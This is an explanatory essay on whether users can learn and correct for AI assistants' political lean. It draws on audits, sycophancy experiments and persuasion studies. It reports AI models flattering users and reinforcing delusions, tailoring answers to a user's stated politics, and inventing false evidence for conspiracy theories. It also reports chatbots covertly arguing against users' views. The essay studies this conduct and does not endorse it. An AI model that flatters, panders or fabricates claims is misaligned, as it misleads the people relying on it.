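Whether an assistant is meant to be neutral or partisan, a user can correct for its lean only if it is stable enough to learn. The reader could estimate the columnist's bias well from four past forecasts because it was the same each time. An assistant's lean might change with the topic, the wording of the question, the model version, the product it runs in and the person asking. If it changes a lot, a user who has learned only its average will often correct by the wrong amount, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

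### Why the 2026 audits disagree

Two audits from 2026 reached almost opposite results about OpenAI's models. One is *The Washington Post*'s test in June, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). Schaul asked six models the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey and told them to answer in no more than 30 words. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. According to The Decoder, the figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost always gave both sides.

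The other audit covered the Swedish election of September 2026. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write roughly 148,000 essays, speeches, social media posts and other texts about 107 political proposals. OpenAI's model was the most balanced in this audit. At least half of its texts were neutral or mixed on 77 of the proposals, compared with 43 for Gemini and 9 for Grok. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models don't support any party and often end up near the middle of Swedish politics.

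Other studies have used different tasks. *Researchers* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) had models take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, and concluded that chatbots are biased and that people shouldn't use them for political advice. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compared the votes models would cast with those parties actually cast.

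| Audit | Task | Scoring | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaul | Answer a policy question in 30 words | A reporter noted whether each answer argued for the left, the right or both | The American left and right |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Write a text about a Swedish proposal | An AI model rated each text from wholly supportive to wholly opposed | The positions of eight Swedish parties |
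| University of Copenhagen | Take a position on a statement from a Danish candidate test | The position on each statement | Two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian |
| Chen and Elderson Nosti | Vote on matters that came before a parliament | Comparison with recorded votes | How real parties voted |

Answer length probably explains part of the disagreement about OpenAI, but it can't explain all of it. Thirty words leave little room for a second side, while the Swedish texts could run to several hundred. Still, Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words 93% of the time, and American readers had already rated OpenAI's models the most slanted in early 2025, when the same questions got longer answers.

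The two audits also tested different OpenAI models, and a question about whether to abolish the electoral college calls for a verdict more than a request for a policy brief does. Because the audits differed in several ways, their results don't show which difference mattered most. A researcher could test the effect of the word limit fairly easily by giving one model the *Post*'s questions with and without it.

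The reference point also matters for the other models. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 were in both audits. The *Post* counted support for single-payer health care as left-leaning, which it is in the United States. In Sweden, where taxes are higher and the welfare state is larger, the same position is much closer to the centre. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar American study found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. An American and a Swede who each corrected the same answer toward the middle of their own country's politics could therefore adjust it in opposite directions.

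The evidence that most models are near the middle of Swedish politics is also weaker than it may seem. Bruinsma and colleagues scored each party's position on a proposal as −2, −1, 1 or 2, and each model's position as the average of its texts, from −2 for wholly opposed to 2 for wholly supportive. A model that wrote only perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, which would place it closest to the party with the mildest views. All six models came out closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable. The researchers also hadn't finished checking the AI's ratings against human ones.

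### Topic and wording

A model's lean is fairly stable when a tester keeps asking the same questions in the same way, so random variation between answers is not the main obstacle to learning it. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three political questionnaires to 26 models ten times each. On most of the scales, over 90% of the variation in scores came from differences between models rather than between one model's attempts.

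But the questionnaires' labels didn't always match what they measured. The Political Compass, which Brookings also used, has a social scale that is meant to run from libertarian to authoritarian. The models' scores on it had almost no correlation (0.05) with their scores on another test's authority scale, but a fairly strong correlation (−0.64) with that test's cultural progressivism scale. A user who reads that a model is "libertarian" may therefore be learning that it is culturally progressive.

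Grok's lean varied widely by topic. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored 1.22 on the Swedish audit's scale, which is strongly in favour, while the other five models averaged −0.03. It was also more supportive of banning burqas in public (1.36 compared with 0.54). Yet across all the issues, it was about equally close to the Social Democrats and the Moderates, the main centre-right party. In the *Post*'s test, it leaned left more often than right overall but argued only the right-wing side on trans rights. A user who corrected for that overall lean would have adjusted its answer on trans rights in the wrong direction.

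Users could still learn a model's lean one topic at a time. Bruinsma and colleagues found that every model except Grok had an average correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with the other models across the 107 proposals. So a user who learns how Claude handles migration has some idea of how Gemini will handle it.

The effect of a request's wording is harder for users to correct for. On average, the five models other than Grok supported the conservative proposal to repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (0.79) almost as strongly as the progressive proposal to introduce a third legal gender (0.83). The researchers' "neutral" requests probably contributed to this. One example asked for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites an argument in favour. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals in response to a neutral request.

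When the researchers explicitly asked for a text against a proposal, the models wrote one 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 83% to 93% for a text in favour. A user who asks why a tax should rise therefore learns very little about whether it should, and the bias in her own question may be the main one she needs to correct for. A columnist's readers don't have this problem, because he chooses his own questions.

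*POW* (2025) cites earlier work in which the same model made different judgments about what is right when researchers questioned it in different languages.

### A preference for existing policies

Some biases don't fit on a left-right scale. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested chatbots for status quo bias, a tendency to demand better reasons for changing something than for leaving it alone. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one of their dilemmas. A political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot recommends against it. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot recommends keeping it.

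The researchers wrote 24 scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. That made 4,800 questions for each of six chatbots. The chatbots favoured going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new.

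Some of this caution may be sensible, because changing a policy has drawbacks of its own and an existing rule may have advantages not stated in the question. But a gap of 36 percentage points is large for two descriptions of the same trade-off.

The political effect of this bias depends on the law where the user lives. A chatbot with the bias would tend to defend a carbon tax in a country that has one and advise against introducing one elsewhere. An audit that scored answers only as left or right could wrongly record the bias as a political lean, or miss it because the two kinds of answer cancel out.

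This is probably the easiest bias in this section to correct for, because its direction is predictable. The choice of chatbot explained only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models showed the same pattern. A user can ask whether to introduce a policy, then start a new chat and ask whether to repeal it. If the assistant prefers the existing arrangement both times, she should give its advice little weight. She shouldn't assume the bias is equally strong on every subject, since the researchers found no strong sign of it in recipes or home heating advice.

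In the Swedish audit, no model mostly opposed any proposal, even ones that would change existing policy, such as adopting the euro. This seems at odds with the Waterloo result, but the difference may come from what the user asks for. A model asked for an essay on adopting the euro argues for it, but it might give a warning if asked for advice on whether to adopt it.

### The app and the developer interface

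Most audits reach a model through a developer interface, or API, which lets a program send it thousands of questions. Both the *Post* and the Swedish researchers did this. But when people use ChatGPT or Claude in an app, the company adds its own system prompt and may add web search, memory and safety filters. It may also send sensitive conversations to a different model.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared models in the ChatGPT app and through the developer interface. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which an AI played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and research assistants graded the replies. Through the developer interface, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion, as it did in the app. It also referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the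 app. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller, and the model behaved slightly worse in the app.

A larger comparison found smaller differences. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the apps and the developer interfaces, using identical questions on general ability, social bias, sycophancy and other topics. On average, the apps scored 3.4 percentage points lower, even though the researchers had turned memory off. Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts to the developer interface didn't reliably close the gap, though these may have been incomplete or out of date.

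Neither study measured political lean, so neither shows whether the *Post* overstated or understated ChatGPT's. ChatGPT would still be far more one-sided than Gemini if political answers also differed by only a few points, but the ranking could change if they differed as much as GPT-4o's behaviour did. OpenAI told the *Post* it couldn't replicate the findings, and Anthropic said the test didn't reflect how most people use its products. Both companies have an interest in saying so, but people using the ChatGPT app only get 30-word answers if they ask for them.

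Web search can add a lean that a test of the model alone would miss. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for and cited when asked about the 2026 US Senate races. Grok used *The New York Times* heavily, while Claude relied on Wikipedia. A model's training ends long before election day, so its answers about a current race depend on the pages it finds, which can change from one day to the next.

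### How much depends on the user

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, which tested ChatGPT in people's own accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT political questions about candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

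Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 then rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side), without knowing which answers had used memory. Asking twice in each setting was important because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary. The difference between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two answers without memory. That is only about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

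On average, memory moved answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. If the shift is the same for both parties, a typical Democrat and a typical Republican would get answers less than 0.2 points apart because of it, a difference too small for either to notice in a single answer.

Individual answers sometimes differed much more. With memory off, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that the judges rated 0. With memory on, she got one rated −3, which recommended the Democratic candidate. But this was one of only two outright recommendations among 576 answers about how to vote, and both came with memory on.

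Most of the shift seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. The Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial differences in tone or sources, although answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. A change in emphasis is harder to spot than an endorsement, especially for a user who already thinks the emphasised points are the important ones.

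These results are preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. The sample was small, the judges were AI models, and the shift toward the user's party passed only the usual threshold for significance. The study may also understate personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. On the current numbers, though, two users could share an estimate of ChatGPT's lean almost as well as two readers of a columnist can share an estimate of the columnist's. Each user also knows her own party, so she knows which way to correct for the small shift toward it.

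Telling a model one's politics can have a far larger effect. Törnberg and Schimmel gave political questionnaires to six models and changed only what the asker said about themselves. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers 70% to 77% of the time when the asker said nothing about themselves. This fell to between 14% and 43% when the question began "As a conservative Republican", and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

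The models seem to have assumed that an unnamed asker wanted a left-leaning answer. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which answer the asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. They usually guessed that the asker was a researcher, pollster or academic. A model's account of its own reasoning isn't very reliable, but this one fits the results, since telling the models that the asker was an AI researcher barely changed their answers.

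The Princeton shift is tiny by comparison, probably because few people state their party before asking about tariffs. The studies also used different models, and Princeton's questions were largely about candidates and events, while the questionnaires asked the models for their opinions. A long chat in which the user's politics gradually become clear falls between these two situations. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested this with AI-played users who never stated their ideology, and found that both ChatGPT and Grok still adjusted to it. The size of the adjustment may depend on the model, since MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* found that cues about identity shifted some models a lot and others much less.

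An AI can give different users different answers without being biased. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models for voting advice on behalf of 36,300 invented voters in Japan's 2026 election. Changing a voter's policy views moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing demographic details moved them by 0.5 to 7. A good voting guide should respond to policy views this way. More surprisingly, left-leaning views led all five models to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. A voter who saw only her own recommendation could not detect this pattern.

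### New versions

Companies can also change a model after users have learned its habits. In mid-April 2023, Brookings confirmed that ChatGPT would write a poem about President Biden but would not write one about Donald Trump. When Brookings checked again in early May, ChatGPT would write one about Trump. A user who was still allowing for the refusal in May would have been correcting for a bias that was no longer there, at least in that form.

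Bigger changes can happen while a model keeps the same name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their results for GPT-5's developer interface in October 2025 with an earlier test from August. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour (such as pushing back on a delusion). In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. A different team ran the August test, so differences in procedure may have contributed to the change, but both teams used the same prompts and the same AI grader. GPT-4o's results hardly changed over the same two months.

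Political lean may be steadier than that. Törnberg and Schimmel gave the same questionnaires to two generations of OpenAI models. On a scale from −2 for left to 2 for right, GPT-4o scored −1.12 on the Political Compass and GPT-5 scored −1.07, so a user who had learned the older model's lean could have kept the same correction. But GPT-5 adjusted much more to the user. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, GPT-4o moved only to −0.50, while GPT-5 moved to 0.47.

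OpenAI's and Google's models also kept their places in the ranking between the 2025 survey and the *Post*'s test, but Grok is harder to judge. Readers rated it the most left-leaning major model in late summer 2025, yet by 2026 it made more right-leaning arguments than any other model in the *Post*'s test and was conservative on several Swedish issues. xAI may have moved it to the right, as Musk had said he wanted, but the studies' methods differed too much to show how far. To find out, researchers would need to ask each new version of Grok the same questions and score the answers the same way.

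### Whether pundits are steadier

Pundits' leans also vary by topic. A libertarian columnist may agree with Republicans on taxes and Democrats on drugs, and regular readers learn to adjust for each subject separately. People also share the chatbots' preference for existing arrangements. So variation by topic and status quo bias don't make an AI much harder to discount than a human source.

People also tailor what they say to the views they expect their audience to hold. A pundit may well sound more moderate on a panel with opponents than on a friendly podcast. Törnberg and Schimmel compare their results to interviewer effects, in which people answer a survey differently depending on who seems to be asking.

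A published column is the same for every reader, so readers can argue about it and a critic can point out its slant to all of them at once. The columnist also chooses the question and its wording, whereas an assistant's user can change both without realising that she has changed the answer's slant. Nobody else sees that answer unless she shares it.

Changes in a pundit's views are also easier to notice. A columnist who changes his mind usually does so in print, where readers can see it and may get an explanation. A company can update an assistant while keeping the same name and layout, so a user may not know that she needs to learn its lean again. But an outsider can test a new model within days, while a newspaper's readers may wait years for enough endorsements to reveal a new owner's politics.

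Overall, pundits are steadier than AI models, mainly because their readers all see the same words and can usually tell when the source has changed. A user can still make rough corrections for an AI's lean. On American disputes about values, she can reasonably expect a mild left lean from most major models, correct less for Gemini, and set separate expectations for Grok on subjects such as migration and gender. Because these leans are uncertain, she also has reason to give the answers somewhat less weight.

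## Whether users can build up a track record for an AI

A user who expects a mild left lean from most major models is relying on other people's measurements. She could also learn from her own experience, as the columnist's reader did from past forecasts. For that to work, the source has to make checkable statements, the user has to find out whether they were right, and somebody has to keep a record of the results. The source also has to stay the same long enough for the record to apply to its next answer.

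In some ways, a heavy user of an AI assistant can build up a track record for it more easily than a newspaper reader can for a pundit. She may ask it dozens of questions a day, and she can quickly check many of the answers, such as by running code or seeing whether a train leaves at the stated time. Her saved chats also give her a dated copy of every answer, and pundits seldom leave a record that is so easy to score.

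But few of those answers are about politics, and many of the political ones, such as whether school vouchers are a good idea, can't be checked. Users also learn mainly about the mistakes that cause them trouble. A user who misses her train finds out that the AI gave her the wrong time, but if its summary of a tax proposal leaves out the main objection, she won't notice unless she comes across the objection elsewhere. Her saved chats don't show how things turned out, so she has to record the results herself. The company may also replace the model while she is still collecting them.

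### Learning with and without feedback

People can learn to correct for an AI's bias quickly when feedback is immediate. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds of a judgment task. In each round, participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then a simulated AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. They decided whether the AI was right, then found out whether they had judged correctly. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy.

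One group had an overconfident AI, whose answers they should have accepted only when it claimed more than 75% confidence. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten. In those last rounds they still accepted 92% of its right answers, so they were correcting for its overconfidence rather than distrusting everything it said.

People had more trouble when the AI's confidence was misleading, so that it was usually right when it sounded unsure. In that group, 44% of participants still did little better than chance toward the end, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

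This was an unusually easy setting, with one kind of question, one number to watch and a result every few seconds. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used something closer to a real chat. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four discussions, some models always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The fifth discussion tested how much that record mattered.

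Participants who saw the correct answer after each discussion followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that a model's record made no difference. People in an earlier test got only 47% of the questions right with two options to choose from, so participants could rarely spot the errors themselves. Someone asking about the effects of a minimum wage is probably in a similar position.

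Participants relied heavily on the models from the beginning, and relied on them less only after seeing mistakes. In a version with feedback that compared AI advisers with human ones, participants followed the AI 83% of the time and the human 65% of the time, and a good record increased reliance on the AI more than on the human. So people take an AI's record into account if someone shows it to them.

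Without a record, users have to judge each answer by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people, who estimated the chance that a model's answer was correct after reading its explanation. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence scores were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

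People judged a model's answers more accurately when the wording of its explanations matched its internal confidence ("I am not sure that the answer is..."). The models tested were older ones, including GPT-3.5, but a more recent review, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), suggests that better wording can help only to a limited extent. It reports that models' own confidence scores typically rank a right answer above a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time on realistic factual questions. In one example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% would require withholding more than half of its correct answers.

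### What one answer suggests about the next

A track record is useful only if past answers help predict future ones. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such predictions. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked again. This produced 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task, from moral philosophy to tracking the positions of football players.

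For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after a wrong answer than after a right one. When they did generalise, they seem to have expected a model's abilities to go together the way a person's do. Someone who can work out a household's marginal propensity to consume can normally do basic arithmetic, but Llama 2, a 2023 model, got the economics question right and the arithmetic wrong.

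Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well eight models would do if people chose when to rely on them. GPT-4 scored highest for users willing to rely on any answer they thought more likely right than wrong, but lowest for users who wanted to be 99% sure, though the scores were very close. GPT-4 could answer more questions than the others, but its good answers also made people too confident about questions it would get wrong. Current models rarely fail such simple sums, so the ranking is out of date. People could still be overconfident, though, if they continue to expect a model's abilities to follow human patterns.

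More recent evidence suggests that people also carry impressions of an AI from one subject to another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people used AI help on three tasks. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which reanalyses the data, reports that the tasks were grammar, travel and questions about images, and that participants did ten rounds of each, learning after every round whether the AI had been right. Those who finished one task with a higher opinion of the AI started the next with higher expectations, though the difference in expectations was only about a third as large as the difference in opinion. This happened even though the AI's accuracy differed between tasks.

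*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* treats it as irrational for users to judge an AI on one task by how well it did another. That seems too strict for everyday use, because a model that is good at one task is often better than average at others. But it would be a mistake to extend this to politics, because an assistant that corrects grammar well isn't any more likely to be even-handed about gun control.

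### Accuracy without even-handedness

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) show how accuracy can hide a bias. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its system prompt. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, one flattered the user mildly, and one flattered the user strongly.

| Version | Correct on general-knowledge questions | Agreed with the user on one set of opinion questions | Final answers correct after a user pushed a wrong one |
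|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strong flattery | 53.6% | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Each opinion question had two possible answers, so a model that ignored the user's view would agree with it about half the time. A user who tested these versions with quiz questions would have found them equally reliable. The quiz questions didn't mention her opinions, so she would have missed that one version barely favoured them and another nearly always endorsed them. A quiz about capitals and chemistry could also miss a model's political lean, because its questions aren't about politics.

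People seem to treat accuracy as a sign of fairness. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026), 1,072 people read a false claim that falling gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low. They then read in an automated fact-check that gun ownership hadn't changed. Half read that the fact-checker was 67% accurate, and the other half read that it was 97% accurate.

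The correction was the same, but people who saw the higher accuracy figure rated the system about 0.29 points less biased on a seven-point scale and found it more reliable. Each extra point of prior trust in AI went with about 0.27 points less perceived bias. The accuracy figure made more difference to people who already trusted AI, so publishing a good record may do least to change the minds of those who are most suspicious.

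Accuracy is some evidence of fairness, because a system that makes fewer mistakes has less room to be biased. But an accuracy figure doesn't show which way the mistakes go. Suppose two fact-checkers each judge 1,000 claims, half from Democrats and half from Republicans. One makes 330 mistakes, split evenly between the parties. The other makes 30, all of them against Republicans. Only the second is biased, but even a Republican would do better with it, because it misjudges 6% of Republican claims and the first misjudges 33%. She should also know that its errors run against her side, which she couldn't learn from its 97% accuracy rate alone.

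In Amaddio and colleagues' 2023 experiment, participants' preferences also influenced their beliefs more when the system's stated accuracy was lower. Those who favoured gun control, and so had a reason to like the false claim, were more likely than others to keep believing it after the correction, but this difference was about a third smaller when the system was described as 97% accurate. Some participants may not have believed the 97% figure, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

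### Flattery that sounds objective

Nobody can give users an accuracy figure for an AI on contested questions, so they may judge it by how fair a conversation felt. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that this impression can be misleading. They found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, and then ran three experiments with 2,405 people.

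In the most realistic of these, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. Half got a model told to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other half got one told to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified. People who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more, thought its answers were better and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

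Some users called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest". An earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that people mentioned objectivity about equally often whether the model had flattered or criticised them. Both models' verdicts were fixed before users told their stories, but users' comments about objectivity didn't distinguish either model from an honest adviser.

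In another of the experiments, flattery had a larger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. Cheng and colleagues measured that belief instead of varying it at random, so the belief may be partly a result of being persuaded. They also compared flattery with blame, and people could have trusted the critical model less because it had condemned them.

Two other studies suggest that dislike of blame isn't the whole explanation. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had people discuss political issues with chatbots, including gun rights and abortion (according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). People saw the chatbots that validated their views as unbiased and those that challenged them as highly biased. This is the hostile media effect, except that a chatbot, unlike a television report,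 can adjust to please each user.

Naveed and Fain told their accuracy-first version to remain respectful and not to disagree for the sake of it. In policy discussions with 200 people, it still averaged 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the version without special instructions. The participants never saw the models' accuracy test results, so they weren't knowingly choosing a less accurate assistant, and they may have been reacting to the accuracy-first version's tone. But a user who judges assistants by how trustworthy they seem could easily prefer the one that gives in when she is wrong.

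Even falsehoods can improve an AI's reputation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with a model that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards.

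| | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief (0–100 scale) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Share of the model's checkable claims that were false | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Rated strength of its arguments (1–5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Increase in trust in AI (1–7 scale) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The group that heard more than twice the share of falsehoods came away trusting AI slightly more than the other group did, though this difference narrowly missed significance when Costello and colleagues repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o. The two groups rated the AI's bias almost identically, even though one group's model had invented evidence for a conspiracy theory and the other's had argued against it.

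The researchers suggest that the debunking model seemed more adversarial because it challenged a theory that participants found partly believable. The model promoting the theory also presented more claims that were new to participants, which is easy for a source that fabricates them.

Feedback worked well when the researchers supplied it. They told people that the promoting model had misled them, then had another chatbot go through that model's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Outside an experiment, a user would usually have to look for that correction herself.

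Asking the same assistant to help test an idea may not be enough. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they had to be even. People who saw random examples that fitted the rule discovered it nearly five times as often as people who worked with an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted what the user already suspected, and its users became more confident because each new example looked like a successful test.

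### Keeping a log

A user can record an assistant's answers to questions that later events will settle, rather than rely on impressions. She might ask whether a bill will pass by June, or what unemployment will be next month, and score the answers against an official source. The table shows what she would know if the assistant were wrong one time in ten. The last column shows how strongly its mistakes would have to favour one party before she could rule out chance by the usual standard.

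| Answers logged | Mistakes found | Error rates still plausible | Split of mistakes that would show a lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% | None is enough |
| 50 | 5 | 3% to 22% | None is enough |
| 100 | 10 | 5% to 18% | 9 to 1 |
| 300 | 30 | 7% to 14% | 21 to 9 |

Fifty answers are enough for a rough idea of how often the assistant is wrong, but if five are wrong and all five mistakes favour the same party, that could still be chance. Suppose that three quarters of the assistant's mistakes favour Democrats. A user who logged 100 answers would see a clear enough split only about a quarter of the time, while one who logged 300 would see it about four times in five. At one answer a day, 300 would take ten months, and the company might have replaced the model by then. A more accurate assistant would take longer to assess. If it were wrong only 2% of the time, the user would need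 about 1,500 answers to collect 30 mistakes.

Asking for numbers is much quicker, because the user can see from each forecast how far off the assistant was and in which direction. Four seat forecasts could be enough, as they were for the columnist's reader, but they would need to come from different elections, since one misleading set of polls could throw off every forecast for the same night. This track record would help the user correct the next seat forecast, but she still wouldn't know how far to discount the assistant's case for higher taxes.

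She also has to choose what to log before she sees the answers. Suppose an assistant makes 20 mistakes, ten favouring each party, and a Democratic user checks 80% of the answers she dislikes but only 20% of those she likes. She will find eight mistakes that favour Republicans and two that favour Democrats. Although every entry in her log will be correct, she will wrongly conclude that the assistant leans right.

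## Whether knowing about the bias reduces its influence

Telling users that an AI assistant leans left takes seconds, far less than the months needed to log its mistakes. If such a warning were enough, users could manage without a track record, as newspaper readers do once they know a paper's politics. In studies of several thousand people, some warnings cut an AI's influence by about half, while others made no difference.

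### How far an ordinary slant moves people

A warning is useful only if the bias would otherwise have some effect. In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers instruct the model to change people's minds, so the results reveal little about someone who just wants information. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this more ordinary case in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had GPT-4o summarise two events in American history, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. 1,912 Americans read these summaries, Wikipedia's, or versions that GPT-4o had written with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. They then answered related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their opinions from 1 (extremely conservative)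 to 5 (extremely liberal).

Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47, readers of the ordinary GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57, and readers of the deliberately liberal summaries averaged 3.67. GPT-4o's default slant therefore had about half the effect of a requested slant. All the summaries were factually accurate and differed only in how they framed the events.

The 0.1-point shift is small (about 0.14 standard deviations) and wasn't significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. The researchers chose events that few people have opinions about. Karell says in Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that the effect would probably not have appeared for a famous event such as the September 11 attacks. Because the study compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, it can't show how much of the gap comes from a liberal chatbot and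 how much from a conservative encyclopedia entry.

An ordinary lean had even less effect in conversations about policy. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that telling a model to argue for one side sharply increased its influence, but a model that answered normally had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

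*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a much longer test with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

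People in the third group could see that the chatbot was arguing with them, and it still moved them ten times as far as it moved the covert group. Openness wasn't the only difference, since their conversation was entirely about the policy, while in the covert group the subject may seldom have come up. But the result shows that an AI can persuade people without hiding its aim. Part of the effect probably fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o about British politics remained a month later.

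### People who notice the bias themselves

Kalla didn't warn anyone about bias. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) didn't either, but it examined whether people noticed a bias on their own. The researchers gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants asked it about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to end. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans, and the model commented on their plans.

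The biased models influenced people in both parties. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. All the models used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different considerations, such as keeping citizens safe or making society more equitable.

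Afterwards, 54% of the people who had used a biased model said it was biased, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that it had influenced them less than the others. This is weak evidence that awareness doesn't help, because people weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias. Some may have noticed because their model's replies were unusually slanted, which would also have changed their opinions more and hidden any benefit of noticing. People were asked about bias after the conversation, so a change of opinion could have affected how biased they thought the model was. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the test may also have been too small to find a difference, since fewer than 200 people used a biased model.

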